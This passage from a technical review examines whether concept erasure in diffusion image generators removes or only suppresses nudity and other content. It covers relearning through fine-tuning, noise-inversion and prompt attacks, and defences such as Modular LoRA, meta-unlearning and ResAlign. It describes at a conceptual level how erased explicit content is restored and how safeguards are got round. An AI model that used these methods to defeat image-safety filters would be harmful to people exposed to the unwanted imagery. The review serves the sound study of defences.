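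Later work on FLUX is inconclusive. Alam and colleagues used ESD to erase harmful content from the model, then fine-tuned it on photographs. The robustness score was 0.682 with English captions and averaged 0.315 with captions in other languages. By their formula, the first score means slightly fewer harmful images after fine-tuning, and the second means a rise of less than one percentage point.

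### Nudity before style

When an erased model is fine-tuned on cartoons, nudity returns before the cartoon style appears, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than teach the model new things. Kim's group generated images throughout early training and measured the share that NudeNet flagged and how closely the images resembled the training pictures. The flagged share rose quickly, while the resemblance grew slowly. In the images they print from every 200 steps, naked figures appear while the pictures still look like photographs. This happened with both full training and LoRA.

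All these images came from one suggestive prompt, which the researchers chose because it produced photographic images at first and cartoons later. The timing could differ for other prompts. Still, the nudity in the earlier, photographic images can't be a false alarm caused by cartoon shapes.

The researchers infer that the weights first move back towards those of the base model and only then towards the new style. They illustrate the idea with a sketch rather than a measurement, but a rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why it is plausible. Let $\Delta$ be the safety change, written as one long vector. Near the base weights, suppose the loss on the new pictures has slope $g$ and curvature $H$. With step size $\mu$, the first training step moves the weights as follows:

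$$\text{base model: } -\mu g\qquad\qquad\text{erased model: } -\mu(g+H\Delta)$$

The erased model's step has an extra part, $-\mu H\Delta$. Its inner product with the safety change $\Delta$ is $-\mu\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta$, which is zero or negative as long as the loss curves upwards around the base weights. So the extra part never strengthens the erasure and usually weakens it.

The size of the initial pull depends on how much the erasure has damaged noise prediction on the new pictures. Erasing nudity should hardly affect a model's ability to denoise a Pokémon, but it may well affect its ability to denoise drawings of people in light clothing. That fits the table, where Pokémon restore the least nudity and the suggestive drawings restore the most. The calculation explains only the initial pull, because real training takes thousands of steps through a far more complicated loss landscape.

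### Adding and subtracting add-ons

When both the erasure and the fine-tuning are LoRAs, the final model is a sum:

$$W'=W_0+\Delta W_{safe}+\Delta W_{ft}$$

Here $W_0$ is the base model, $\Delta W_{safe}$ is the safety add-on, and $\Delta W_{ft}$ is what the model learned from the cartoons. Anyone with the separate parts can add or subtract them to see what each one does. Kim and colleagues did this with ESD and the Pokémon pictures.

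They began with $W_0-\Delta W_{safe}$, the base model with the safety change subtracted from its weights. Given a suggestive prompt that did not ask for nudity, it produced more nudity than the base model did, as would be expected if the safety add-on had mainly learned to push images away from nudity.

Next they tried $W_0-\Delta W_{ft}$, the base model with the effect of the cartoon training reversed. When prompted explicitly for nudity, it produced somewhat less than the base model did. This is much more surprising, because the Pokémon pictures should not have taught the add-on anything about nudity.

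The result makes sense if the fine-tuning add-on contains a reversed copy of part of the safety change:

$$\Delta W_{ft}\approx\Delta W_{style}-k\,\Delta W_{safe}$$

where $k$ is the fraction that training has undone. Subtracting this add-on from the base model gives $W_0+k\,\Delta W_{safe}-\Delta W_{style}$, which includes a weakened dose of the safety change. Adding it to the base model gives $W_0-k\,\Delta W_{safe}+\Delta W_{style}$, which should draw more nudity than cartoon training alone would cause.

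Another experiment in the paper comes close to testing that prediction. The researchers trained two add-ons on five photographs of a sneaker, one with the safety add-on attached and one without it. They then attached each to the base model, without the safety add-on, and gave both models an explicit prompt. With the add-on trained alongside the safety add-on, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% for the other. The training photographs were the same, so the difference must come from what the first add-on learned while the erasure was in place.

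This is better evidence than the subtractions, for which Kim's group show sample images from only one prompt each and no scores. Subtracting any add-on might disturb a model enough to change how often it generates naked bodies. Kim's group do not report the angle between the two add-ons, which would be a more direct check because a reversed copy should point partly the opposite way.

### Modular LoRA

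The remedy follows from the arithmetic. If an add-on learns to undo the erasure only because the erasure is present during training, the developer can take the erasure out first. Modular LoRA has four steps:

1. Train the safety change as a separate LoRA, $\Delta W_{safe}$.
2. Detach it, which leaves the base model.
3. Fine-tune the base model on the new pictures to get a new add-on, $\Delta W^{*}_{ft}$.
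4. Attach both add-ons before generating images.

The final model is

$$W^{*}=W_0+\Delta W_{safe}+\Delta W^{*}_{ft}$$

In the rough calculation above, this removes the term $-\mu H\Delta$, because training now starts from the base weights.

On the same prompts as in the earlier table, the percentages of images with exposed body parts were:

| Model | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Anime drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
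| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the anime drawings raised ESD's score to 25.3% and SDD's to 38.5%. On ordinary prompts, the modular version of SDD produced exposed body parts in at most 1% of images. The cartoons themselves may partly explain why SDD's score sometimes fell below its starting value, since they also lowered the base model's score.

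Modular LoRA did less well on a broader category of harmful content, which the researchers measured with Q16. After training on the anime drawings, the rate was 52.3% with Modular LoRA and 69.4% with ordinary LoRA. Most of that 52.3% was already present before the training, since ESD's original erasure had left the rate at 41.4%.

The loss in quality seems small. Before any fine-tuning, the LoRA version of ESD had almost the same FID as the full version (17.95 and 17.97). Models personalised through Modular LoRA reproduced their new subjects about as well as fully fine-tuned ones.

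A developer could instead erase the concept again after fine-tuning. When Alam and colleagues tried this, ESD recovered 81% of its original safety level and RECE recovered 86%. They call the result preliminary and do not give the rates behind the percentages. This would also work when the safety change is not available separately.

Modular LoRA suits a company that keeps the weights on its own machines. The company can detach the safety add-on, train the model on a customer's pictures and reattach the add-on before the customer generates anything. The method also helps honest users who download the model and the add-on separately and follow the same steps.

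The safety add-on does not stop someone who holds the weights and wants nudity, because that person can leave it off. Merging it into the released weights would not help if the base model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is. A service that let customers download their fine-tuned add-ons would have a similar problem, since customers could attach those add-ons to a public copy of the base model. Kim and colleagues state that malicious users are outside the paper's scope.

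### If someone poisoned the cartoons

The paper does not test Modular LoRA on poisoned data. It argues that harmful pictures are relatively easy to filter out. This is optimistic, given how differently safety classifiers judge the same images. Li and colleagues did mix explicit pictures into harmless sets, but they did not include Modular LoRA in that test.

There is some reason to think that detaching the safety add-on would weaken the effect of the poison as well as that of the harmless pictures. A base model already predicts noise well on explicit pictures with accurate captions, so training on a few of them should change it little. An erased model predicts noise badly on the same pictures and would learn more from each.

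But the add-on can still learn from the poison, and the safety add-on may not suppress what it learns. The risk seems greatest when a poisoned sample pairs an explicit picture with an innocent caption, as in the cat experiment by Wu and colleagues. The base model lacks that association, so training would add it. ESD and SDD both train the safety change on the name of the erased concept, which an innocent prompt never mentions.

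The suggestive anime drawings are the closest to poisoned data in Kim's experiments. On the most explicit prompts, training on them raised the modular ESD model's nudity rate from 8% to 19%, while training on the Pokémon pictures lowered it to 5%. The content of the pictures therefore still mattered when the erasure was detached during training, and openly explicit pictures could well have a larger effect.

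## Whether erased images were removed or only suppressed

The Pokémon pictures contained no naked people, so the nudity that returned after training on them probably came from knowledge that the erasure had left in the weights. It is harder to establish how much an erasure leaves behind. Papers often conclude that a concept is "still there" without describing how a model would behave if the concept were gone.

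### Two claims and a test

An erasure has removed a model's knowledge of some content if the erased model relearns that content no faster than a comparable model that never saw it. The erasure has only suppressed the knowledge if the model still has what it needs to draw the content but prompts no longer activate it. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), an early erasure method, aims for suppression, since it defines forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content.

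Many models will fall somewhere between the two, so a scale is more useful than a verdict. Suppose a researcher trains the erased model and the never-exposed model on the same explicit pictures, and each reaches a given nudity score after $T_E$ and $T_N$ steps respectively. The share of the learning that the erased model could skip is

$$k=1-\frac{T_E}{T_N}$$

A value of $k$ near zero means removal, and a value near one means suppression. If the never-exposed model needs 400 steps and the erased model needs 100, $k$ is 0.75.

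A high $k$ is good evidence that knowledge remained, but a low $k$ is weaker evidence that it was removed. ESD trains a model to steer away from nudity, and fine-tuning has to undo that training as well as supply any missing knowledge. An ESD model could therefore relearn slowly even if it had lost no knowledge.

The comparison model is also hard to obtain, because it must have the same architecture as the base model and be trained the same way, but without the content in question. Friedrich and colleagues trained a generator of roughly this kind on data without unsafe images, but they were not studying erasure. None of the experiments below includes such a model, so none measures $k$, and the evidence for either claim is indirect.

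### What relearning can show

Relearning from explicit pictures is the weakest evidence that a concept was only suppressed, because such pictures can teach a concept from scratch, as Wu and colleagues' memes did. Gao and colleagues found that their erased models relearned nudity quickly, but this would be stronger evidence if they had also measured how long a model that had never seen nudity took to learn it.

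Tae and colleagues retrained erased versions of two generators. The average nudity rate rose from 7.60% to 50.47% for FLUX.1-dev and from 8.60% to 40.29% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the base model supplied both the training pictures and the predictions that the erased model was trained to copy, so the experiment cannot show what the erased model had kept after erasure.

Relearning from harmless pictures is much better evidence that erased images were only suppressed, since the data contain nothing explicit to learn from. The strongest case is still the return of celebrities' faces after training on other people. The evidence for nudity is less clear because a model that has learned skin, swimwear and anatomy might assemble a naked body without having kept any specific memory of one. Friedrich and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning increased unsafe output even in their model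 trained without unsafe images.

Two of Kim and colleagues' results count against that explanation for ESD and SDD. The same cartoons lowered the base model's nudity score, and the add-on trained on them seemed to contain a reversed copy of part of the safety change. I think retained knowledge is the best explanation for those two methods. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also concludes that ESD forgets only temporarily, and uses the term "short-term forgetting" for erasure that a model can quickly reverse.

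A third kind of test keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input that brings the content back. The model cannot learn anything new during such a test, but the input itself may contain the content, especially if it is large. A few words cannot encode a picture, so if an oddly worded prompt produces a naked body, the knowledge almost certainly came from the weights. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, could encode the whole picture, because it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture that the model generates from it.

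### Searching for a starting noise

With a deterministic sampling method called DDIM, the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Inversion runs this process backwards, starting with a finished picture and looking for noise from which the model would produce it. The argument is that if an erased model can regenerate a nude picture from such noise with an empty prompt, it can still draw nudity, and the erasure has only stopped words in the prompt from producing it.

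In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied inversion to models from nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity. For each picture of an erased concept, they found a starting noise from which the model closely reproduced it. A very unnatural starting noise would prove little, so for each concept they also measured how far these noises were from the random noise that a model normally starts from, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 would mean that the noises for the erased concept were as plausible as those for ordinary photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the base model.

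These tests supplied each picture's caption during inversion, so they did not fully separate visual knowledge from the response to words. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, dropped the caption in March 2026. Without text, each backward step has to satisfy

$$x_t=a_t\,x_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\emptyset)$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the cleaner picture, $x_t$ is the noisier one, and the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$. The unknown $x_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion avoids the difficulty by predicting the noise from $x_{t-1}$ instead, and the errors build up over the steps. TINA uses that answer as a first guess and then adjusts $x_t$ until the two sides nearly agree.

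*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), the same group's later version, adds a safeguard against false reconstructions. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which NudeNet detected nudity. For comparison, the second column shows UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang and colleagues' attack with optimised prompts, and the third shows an attack that learns an embedding for a new word from explicit pictures.

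| Erased model | Optimised prompt | Learned word | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05 | 74.65 | 82.39 | 86.44 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89 | 54.93 | 97.89 | 100.00 |
| UCE | 78.87 | 49.30 | 82.39 | 97.46 |
| MACE | 81.69 | 50.00 | 92.96 | 93.22 |
| RECE | 63.38 | 66.90 | 80.28 | 93.22 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24 | 76.76 | 78.87 | 92.37 |
| SalUn | 13.38 | 2.82 | 71.13 | 73.73 |
| STEREO | 25.35 | 16.90 | 80.99 | 97.46 |

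(STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that revive a concept and then erases those too.)

For the first five models, the prompt column alone is strong evidence of suppression, because a few optimised tokens brought nudity back in most cases. SalUn and STEREO resisted the two text-based attacks fairly well, so the evidence that nudity was suppressed rather than removed in them comes mainly from inversion.

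The last two columns are not directly comparable because the test sets probably differed. The published percentages match whole numbers of images out of 142 for TINA and 118 for TINA+. NudeNet also gives false alarms, which make the exact figures unreliable and led Xiang and colleagues to use a different nudity test in the VisualErase paper.

The score also depends on how thoroughly the researcher searches. On an ESD model that had erased tench, a kind of fish, standard inversion with the caption recovered the fish in 30% of cases. TINA recovered it in 46% of cases with too little adjustment and 70% with enough. A low score may therefore reflect a poor search, so inversion is better suited to finding retained knowledge than to proving that it is gone.

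Inversion has limited use as an attack because it starts from the picture it is meant to produce, and someone who already has an explicit picture gains little by getting an erased model to draw it again. In both papers, the target pictures came from the unerased model.

### Whether the noise already contains the picture

The obvious objection is that inversion might reconstruct pictures that a model never learned. A simple case, which is not in the papers, shows how. Imagine a network that always predicts zero noise and so knows nothing about any picture. In the equation above, the second term vanishes and each step only shrinks the picture a little. The final "noise" is a faint copy of the original,

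$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_0$$

and running the sampler forwards enlarges the copy until the original is back. By the standard of reconstruction alone, this network remembers everything. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for erased models, similarly notes that a noise obtained by inversion already preserves information about the concept.

One detail in Rusanovsky and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. The models recreated nudity and parachutes more accurately than churches and Van Gogh paintings, which the researchers attribute to smooth surfaces being easier to reproduce than bricks and brushstrokes. Accuracy therefore depended partly on the texture of the pictures, regardless of what the models had retained about them.

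Xiang and colleagues tested the objection in their second paper and found it serious. They ran TINA on an untrained network with random weights, and it "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of 50 cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. In the March paper, TINA had recovered Van Gogh's style from the ESD model in 70% of cases and from the STEREO model in 44%. The untrained network's rate for Van Gogh's style was close to ESD's and higher than STEREO's, so those style results are poor evidence that the erased models had kept anything.

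Their reply is that the untrained network gets there by an unnatural path. As a picture becomes noisier, the sum of its squared values, which they call its energy, should on average follow

$$\mathbb E\lVert x_t\rVert^2=\bar\alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $D$ is 16,384. The energy should rise towards $D$, since a clean compressed picture normally has less than that. In the zero-predicting network it falls towards zero instead, and Xiang and colleagues observed the same kind of collapse in their untrained one. TINA+ penalises any path whose energy falls far below the expected value. It also skips the earliest part of the search, where small numerical errors matter most, by adding ordinary random noise to the picture first.

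With both changes, the untrained network recovered neither Van Gogh's style nor Taylor Swift's face in any of the 50 cases. The erased models still produced the style in 46% to 74% of cases, within ten percentage points of their earlier scores. TINA+ therefore answers the simplest version of the objection.

I don't think this settles the matter. An untrained network has never seen Van Gogh's work, but it also hasn't learned to remove noise from any picture, and the energy penalty detects that inability to remove noise. Settling the matter requires a comparison with a model that generates images well but never saw the content. Its energy would probably stay within the normal range, as it does in ordinary Stable Diffusion, where the penalty had almost no effect on the path. It is unknown whether TINA+ could make such a model reproduce a nude picture.

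Some evidence suggests that a trained model can reproduce pictures unlike those it learned from. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model that had erased churches. After they regenerated the scramble and put the squares back in order, a classifier no longer recognised a church, but a looser measure of similarity to the word "church" had dropped by only 10%. They acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for the task, but point out that the model regenerated the scramble less accurately than the original church picture and needed a less likely starting noise to do so.

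Their published likelihoods show that the noise for the scramble had an energy about seven standard deviations above what random noise should have. The TINA+ penalty applies only when energy is too low, so it would not penalise this kind of unnatural path. Energy is also a single number summarising 16,384 others, so noise could have the right total and still contain a faint outline of the picture.

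The controls also leave out nudity, for which TINA+ reports its highest average, 91.74%. If smooth pictures are easier to reconstruct, a network without the relevant knowledge might do better on nudity than on Van Gogh. A separate analysis in the paper doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers ran the starting noises for each of four erased objects through the model that had erased that object. The noises produced clearly different activity inside the network for each object, but those differences may reflect the four different models.

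Recovery rates are more informative when compared with the rate for the unerased model. Xiang and colleagues report in the VisualErase paper that TINA+ recovers Van Gogh's style from unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76% of cases. The rate after erasure with MACE is 72%, which is almost no reduction. The rate after STEREO is 46%, which suggests that STEREO removed some of the model's ability to produce the style, or at least made it harder to reach.

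After VisualErase, the figure was zero, and general picture quality stayed close to the base model's. A working generator can therefore fail the test, so the starting noise alone does not guarantee success. The zero doesn't show that VisualErase removed the knowledge, because the method trains the model's empty-prompt predictions to turn Van Gogh paintings into realistic pictures. That training may have blocked the route TINA+ uses, much as ESD blocks the route from the concept's name.

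### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Kevin Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) offers a competing account, in which some erasure methods suppress a concept and others come closer to removing it. In what the paper calls guidance-based avoidance, the model is steered away from a concept it may still retain. In destruction-based removal, the model is still guided towards the concept but has become unlikely to produce it, so it produces something similar instead.

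Removing a concept and suppressing it should leave different traces during erasure. As the researchers increased the strength of ESD, a prompt for the erased concept gave increasingly varied pictures, like those from an empty prompt. Two other methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, tended to settle on one consistent substitute. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting noise on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes the model towards the concept and then applies the opposite change to the original weights.

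The researchers erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, and tried to bring them back in several ways. The table shows the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier detected the concept. For the "finish" columns, the base model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The last column covers unrelated concepts, so higher is better there.

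| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Finish after 5 steps | Finish after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
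| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts, but they differ on the other tests. The "finish" tests partly avoid the inversion objection. A partly finished picture also carries information about the concept, but every erased model gets the same kind of help. UCE turned the picture into the concept in 62% of cases and gradient ascent in 3%, so the difference must come from the weights.

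General damage explains some of that gap, since gradient ascent also lowered accuracy on unrelated concepts to 52%. It can't explain all of it, because the model lost far more of the erased concept than of the others. The methods that best resisted restoration also did the most harm to other concepts, as one would expect if knowledge of a concept overlaps with knowledge of its neighbours. Developers who want to remove a concept rather than suppress it may therefore have to accept a generator that draws other concepts less accurately.

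Lu and colleagues accept that the distinction between removal and suppression isn't absolute, and their results for STEREO and task vectors show why partial removal needs its own category. With STEREO, the erased concept almost never appeared after five steps of help, but it came back in 21% of cases after ten. In another test, they added extra noise during generation and kept the best of several attempts, which recovered the concept from task-vector models in 11% of cases.

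The researchers also masked part of a picture of the concept and had each model fill in the gap. The classifier found the concept in 62% of the completed pictures even after gradient ascent, but this test was less informative than some of the others because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the unmasked part.

Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, and they put abstract ideas such as violence outside the scope of their study. Their probes also did not involve further training. A model that gradient ascent has pushed away from a concept might behave as if it had never been trained on that concept, yet still relearn it in a few steps. The evidence for removal is therefore less direct than the evidence for suppression, since a single recovery that the input cannot explain is enough to show suppression.

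UCE's results suggest that erasure can hold up under unrelated fine-tuning even when it only suppresses a concept. A learned word recovered UCE's erased concepts in 71% of pictures, the highest rate in the table, so much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Yet in Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test, fine-tuning on other people's faces revived hardly any of the celebrities UCE had erased. The two experiments used different concepts, but UCE probably blocks the link from a name to its concept in a way that unrelated training doesn't undo. Poisoned pictures with accurate captions would train that link directly.

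## Training erased models to resist relearning

Ordinary erasure methods control only how a model behaves at release. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and neither ESD's loss nor UCE's formula accounts for what the model will draw afterward. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make erasure withstand fine-tuning. Most of them fine-tune a temporary copy of the model during erasure, check how much erased content returns, and adjust the original so that less will return when it is fine-tuned. Modular LoRA also protects an erasure from later training, but only if the person doing the training follows its steps. Simulating fine-tuning in this way needs no cooperation, so in principle it could work even against someone who wants the erased content back.

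### Meta-unlearning

Gao and colleagues named their method after meta-learning, in which a program looks for starting weights that pick up new tasks quickly. They look for starting weights that pick up one particular task slowly. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program copies the current weights, $\theta$.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on a sample of harmful pictures, as an attacker would, which gives new weights $\theta^{FT}$.
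3. It measures how well the copy now predicts noise on the harmful pictures and on a set of harmless ones.
4. It discards the copy and adjusts $\theta$ so that the same fine-tuning would leave the next copy worse at both.

For ESD and SDD, the adjustment also includes the usual erasure loss. UCE and RECE have no training loss, so the researchers apply each method's formula before running the rounds. The rounds use pictures from Stable Diffusion, but the later tests use pictures from FLUX, so the defence has to work against pictures from a different generator.

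Let $\mathcal L$ be the ordinary noise-prediction loss, $D_h$ the harmful pictures and $D_s$ the harmless ones. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{meta}=-\mathcal L(\theta^{FT};D_h)-\zeta\left[\mathcal L(\theta^{FT};D_s)-\mathcal L(\theta;D_s)\right]$$

The first term rewards a high loss on harmful pictures after the simulated attack. The bracket measures how much worse the attack made the model at drawing harmless pictures, and the minus sign in front of it means that training rewards this damage too. Gao and colleagues describe the intended effect as self-destruction. If an attacker teaches the model nudity, it should become worse at drawing related things, such as women in general. The number $\zeta$ sets the weight of the reward for this damage.

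A first-order approximation makes the objective easier to interpret. Suppose the simulated attack is a single step of size $\tau$, and write $g_h$ and $g_s$ for the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless pictures. Then $\theta^{FT}=\theta-\tau g_h$, and for small $\tau$

$$\mathcal L_{meta}\approx-\mathcal L(\theta;D_h)+\tau\lVert g_h\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_h^{T}g_s$$

Minimising the first term erases more by making the model worse at generating harmful pictures before any attack. The second term is the squared length of the harmful gradient, which determines how fast the loss falls when someone starts training on harmful pictures. Shrinking it puts the model on a plateau where the attacker's first training steps barely lower the loss.

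The third term depends on the angle between the two gradients. A step of $-\tau g_h$ changes the loss on harmless pictures by about $-\tau g_h^{T}g_s$. If $g_h^{T}g_s$ is positive, learning nudity also improves the harmless pictures. Training pushes this product below zero, so that the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart and each step towards nudity makes the harmless pictures worse.

This analysis covers only the region near the starting weights. An attacker who trains for long enough leaves that flat region, and the approximation doesn't limit how steep the loss becomes outside it. A small gradient also slows some kinds of training more than others. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size, so a gradient ten times smaller can still produce a step of about the same length. Gao and colleagues tried Adam and two simpler update rules and got scores between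 25% and 27% with all three, but they don't say clearly whether they changed the rule in the simulated attack or the real one.

The first of two checks on the self-destruction mechanism tracked the gradient product during meta-unlearning on a UCE model. The product fluctuated a lot but tended to fall. This run trained only one cross-attention layer, and a downward trend doesn't establish that the product became negative.

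In the second check, the researchers fine-tuned a meta-unlearned UCE model on explicit pictures and, during the first twelve steps, repeatedly asked it to draw a woman. After one step, the picture had no human features, as intended. But as training on the same explicit pictures continued, women began to reappear within the twelve steps, though the quality remained fairly low.

### Meta-unlearned models after 300 steps

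In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues tested six meta-unlearned models after four lengths of training on each of three picture sets. All 72 nudity scores were lower than those of the ordinary erased models. The next table shows the results after 300 steps, in per cent. The last two columns subtract each model's clean-run score.

| Erased model | Several prompts, ordinary | Several prompts, meta | Clean, meta | Explicit minus clean, ordinary | Explicit minus clean, meta |
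|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 34.51 | 26.06 | 4.23 | 19.72 | 21.83 |
| ESD-u-3 | 33.80 | 26.76 | 2.82 | 27.46 | 23.94 |
| ESD-f-3 | 55.63 | 33.10 | 5.63 | 40.84 | 27.47 |
| SDD | 54.23 | 48.59 | 7.75 | 35.92 | 40.84 |
| UCE | 36.62 | 25.35 | 4.23 | 9.86 | 21.12 |
| RECE | 22.54 | 13.38 | 5.63 | 14.79 | 7.75 |

The size of the benefit is uncertain for most individual models. ESD-u-1 improved by 12 images out of 142, about one and a half standard errors, and SDD improved by 8 images. Only ESD-f-3 improved much more than chance would explain.

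Part of the improvement also came before fine-tuning. Meta-unlearning lowered UCE's starting nudity score from 16.90% to 1.41%, while all the ESD and SDD versions started at zero. During fine-tuning, the score rose by 26 points for the meta-unlearned ESD-u-1 and 28 for the ordinary one, but by 24 points for the meta-unlearned UCE and 20 for the ordinary one.

The last two columns show a similar pattern. For three of the six methods, training on explicit pictures raised the score further above the clean-run score after meta-unlearning than before. Meta-unlearning protected more consistently against harmless training, where UCE's score dropped from 26.76% to 4.23%. Gao and colleagues designed the method to resist malicious fine-tuning, but on these numbers it may be more useful to a studio that trains on harmless pictures.

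When models are fine-tuned on explicit pictures, meta-unlearning mostly delays relearning. The meta-unlearned ESD-u-1 needed 300 steps to reach 26%, which the ordinary version passed between 100 and 200 steps. The delay was clearest at the start, as the gradient-norm term would predict. After 50 steps, ESD-f-3 scored 2% with meta-unlearning and 32% without it, but after 100 steps the meta-unlearned version had reached 26%. The tests stop at 300 steps, so they don't show whether the two versions eventually reach the same score.

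The choice of erasure method mattered more than adding meta-unlearning. Ordinary RECE ended at 22.54%, lower than the meta-unlearned version of every method except RECE. It beat meta-unlearned ESD-u-1 by only five images in this test, but by 22 images on the one-prompt set (22.54% against 38.03%).

ESD-u-3 resisted malicious fine-tuning less well when its training simulated more steps of the attack. Its nudity score after the attack was 26.76% with one simulated step, 28.17% with three and 32.39% with five, which is nearly the ordinary model's score. Image quality improved over the same range, so there may be a trade-off between image quality and resistance to retraining. However, the nudity scores differ by only a few images.

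Meta-unlearning otherwise did little harm to image quality. FID worsened by at most 1.6 points, for UCE, and improved for two of the ESD versions. Meta-unlearning gave almost no protection against adversarial prompts. An attack that succeeded in 64.79% of cases against ordinary RECE still succeeded in 62.68% against the meta-unlearned version.

### ResAlign's longer view of fine-tuning

ResAlign also rehearses fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues wanted an estimate of its effects that would hold beyond the first step or two. Their objective is

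$$\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta)+\alpha\mathcal R(\theta)+\beta\left[\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta^{FT})-\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal L_{harm}$ is the noise-prediction loss on explicit pictures with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model bad at denoising them. The term $\mathcal R$ keeps predictions for harmless prompts close to the base model's. The bracket measures the harmful ability the model regains during simulated fine-tuning, which the developer wants to reduce. Unlike meta-unlearning, ResAlign doesn't reward damage to harmless abilities.

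To reduce the bracketed term, the program must work out how a small change in the starting weights would alter the weights at the end of fine-tuning. An exact calculation goes back through every step of the simulated run, and a large graphics processor could handle only three steps for Stable Diffusion. A common shortcut assumes that any change in the starting weights carries through unaltered to the final weights. Li and colleagues say that meta-unlearning uses this shortcut, but Gao and colleagues describe differentiating through the simulated step.

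ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\theta^{FT}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal L_{FT}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the fine-tuning loss, and the second is a penalty for moving far from the starting weights $\theta$. The minimum of this sum, as a function of $\theta$, is called a Moreau envelope. Real fine-tuning doesn't include the penalty. It represents the effect of brief training, since people usually train a good generator only briefly and its weights stay close to where they began.

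The benefit is that the program no longer needs to know the path that training took. At the solution, the slope of the whole expression is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal L_{FT}(\theta^{FT})+(\theta^{FT}-\theta)/\gamma=0$. Differentiating this condition gives the effect of the starting weights on the harm that remains after fine-tuning:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta^{FT})=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta^{FT}}\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta^{FT})$$

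where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the fine-tuning loss curves.

In a single direction with curvature $h$, the matrix reduces to the factor $1/(1+\gamma h)$. If the loss is flat in that direction, the factor is 1 and a change to the starting weight survives fine-tuning in full. If the loss is steeply curved, the factor is small because fine-tuning pulls the weight towards the value that minimizes the fine-tuning loss. ResAlign therefore concentrates its updates in directions where changes will survive fine-tuning, whereas the simple shortcut would treat all directions equally.

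Inverting the matrix directly would be far too expensive, so the program approximates the result in five rounds. For one direction, these amount to the first five terms of a series:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma h}\approx 1-\gamma h+(\gamma h)^2-(\gamma h)^3+(\gamma h)^4$$

This works only if $\gamma h$ is between −1 and 1. At $\gamma h=0.5$, the five terms give 0.69, close to the true value of 0.67. At $\gamma h=2$, they give 11, but the true value is 0.33. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and report that the calculation settles quickly, but they don't report the curvatures. They also find that larger values of $\gamma$ make training less stable, which fits this limit.

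### Varying the simulated fine-tuning

A developer can't know what data or training method the next user will choose. Li and colleagues therefore draw a new combination of pictures, number of steps, learning rate, loss and optimiser for each rehearsal. Some rehearsals change all the weights and others use LoRA. The researchers average the effects over several rehearsals before adjusting the model.

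Varying the rehearsals contributed much more than the Moreau envelope. The researchers added ResAlign's components one at a time and fine-tuned each version on harmless DreamBench++ pictures. The nudity score was 22.66% without any rehearsal-based component. It fell to 18.26% with the envelope calculation, to 3.22% when they also varied the simulated data, and to 1.86% when they also varied the training method. Adding the components in a different order could change how much each seems to contribute. In a separate comparison on DiffusionDB, the simple shortcut scored 16% and the envelope 7%, so the calculation seems to matter once the rehearsals are varied.

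The paper also offers a theoretical reason why ResAlign works. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount $\sigma z$, with no preferred direction among $d$ weights, the expected change in harm is

$$\mathbb E\left[\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta+\sigma z)-\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta)\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2\mathcal L_{harm}(\theta)\right)$$

The trace, Tr, adds up the curvature in every direction. By penalising regained harm, ResAlign should therefore favour flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference.

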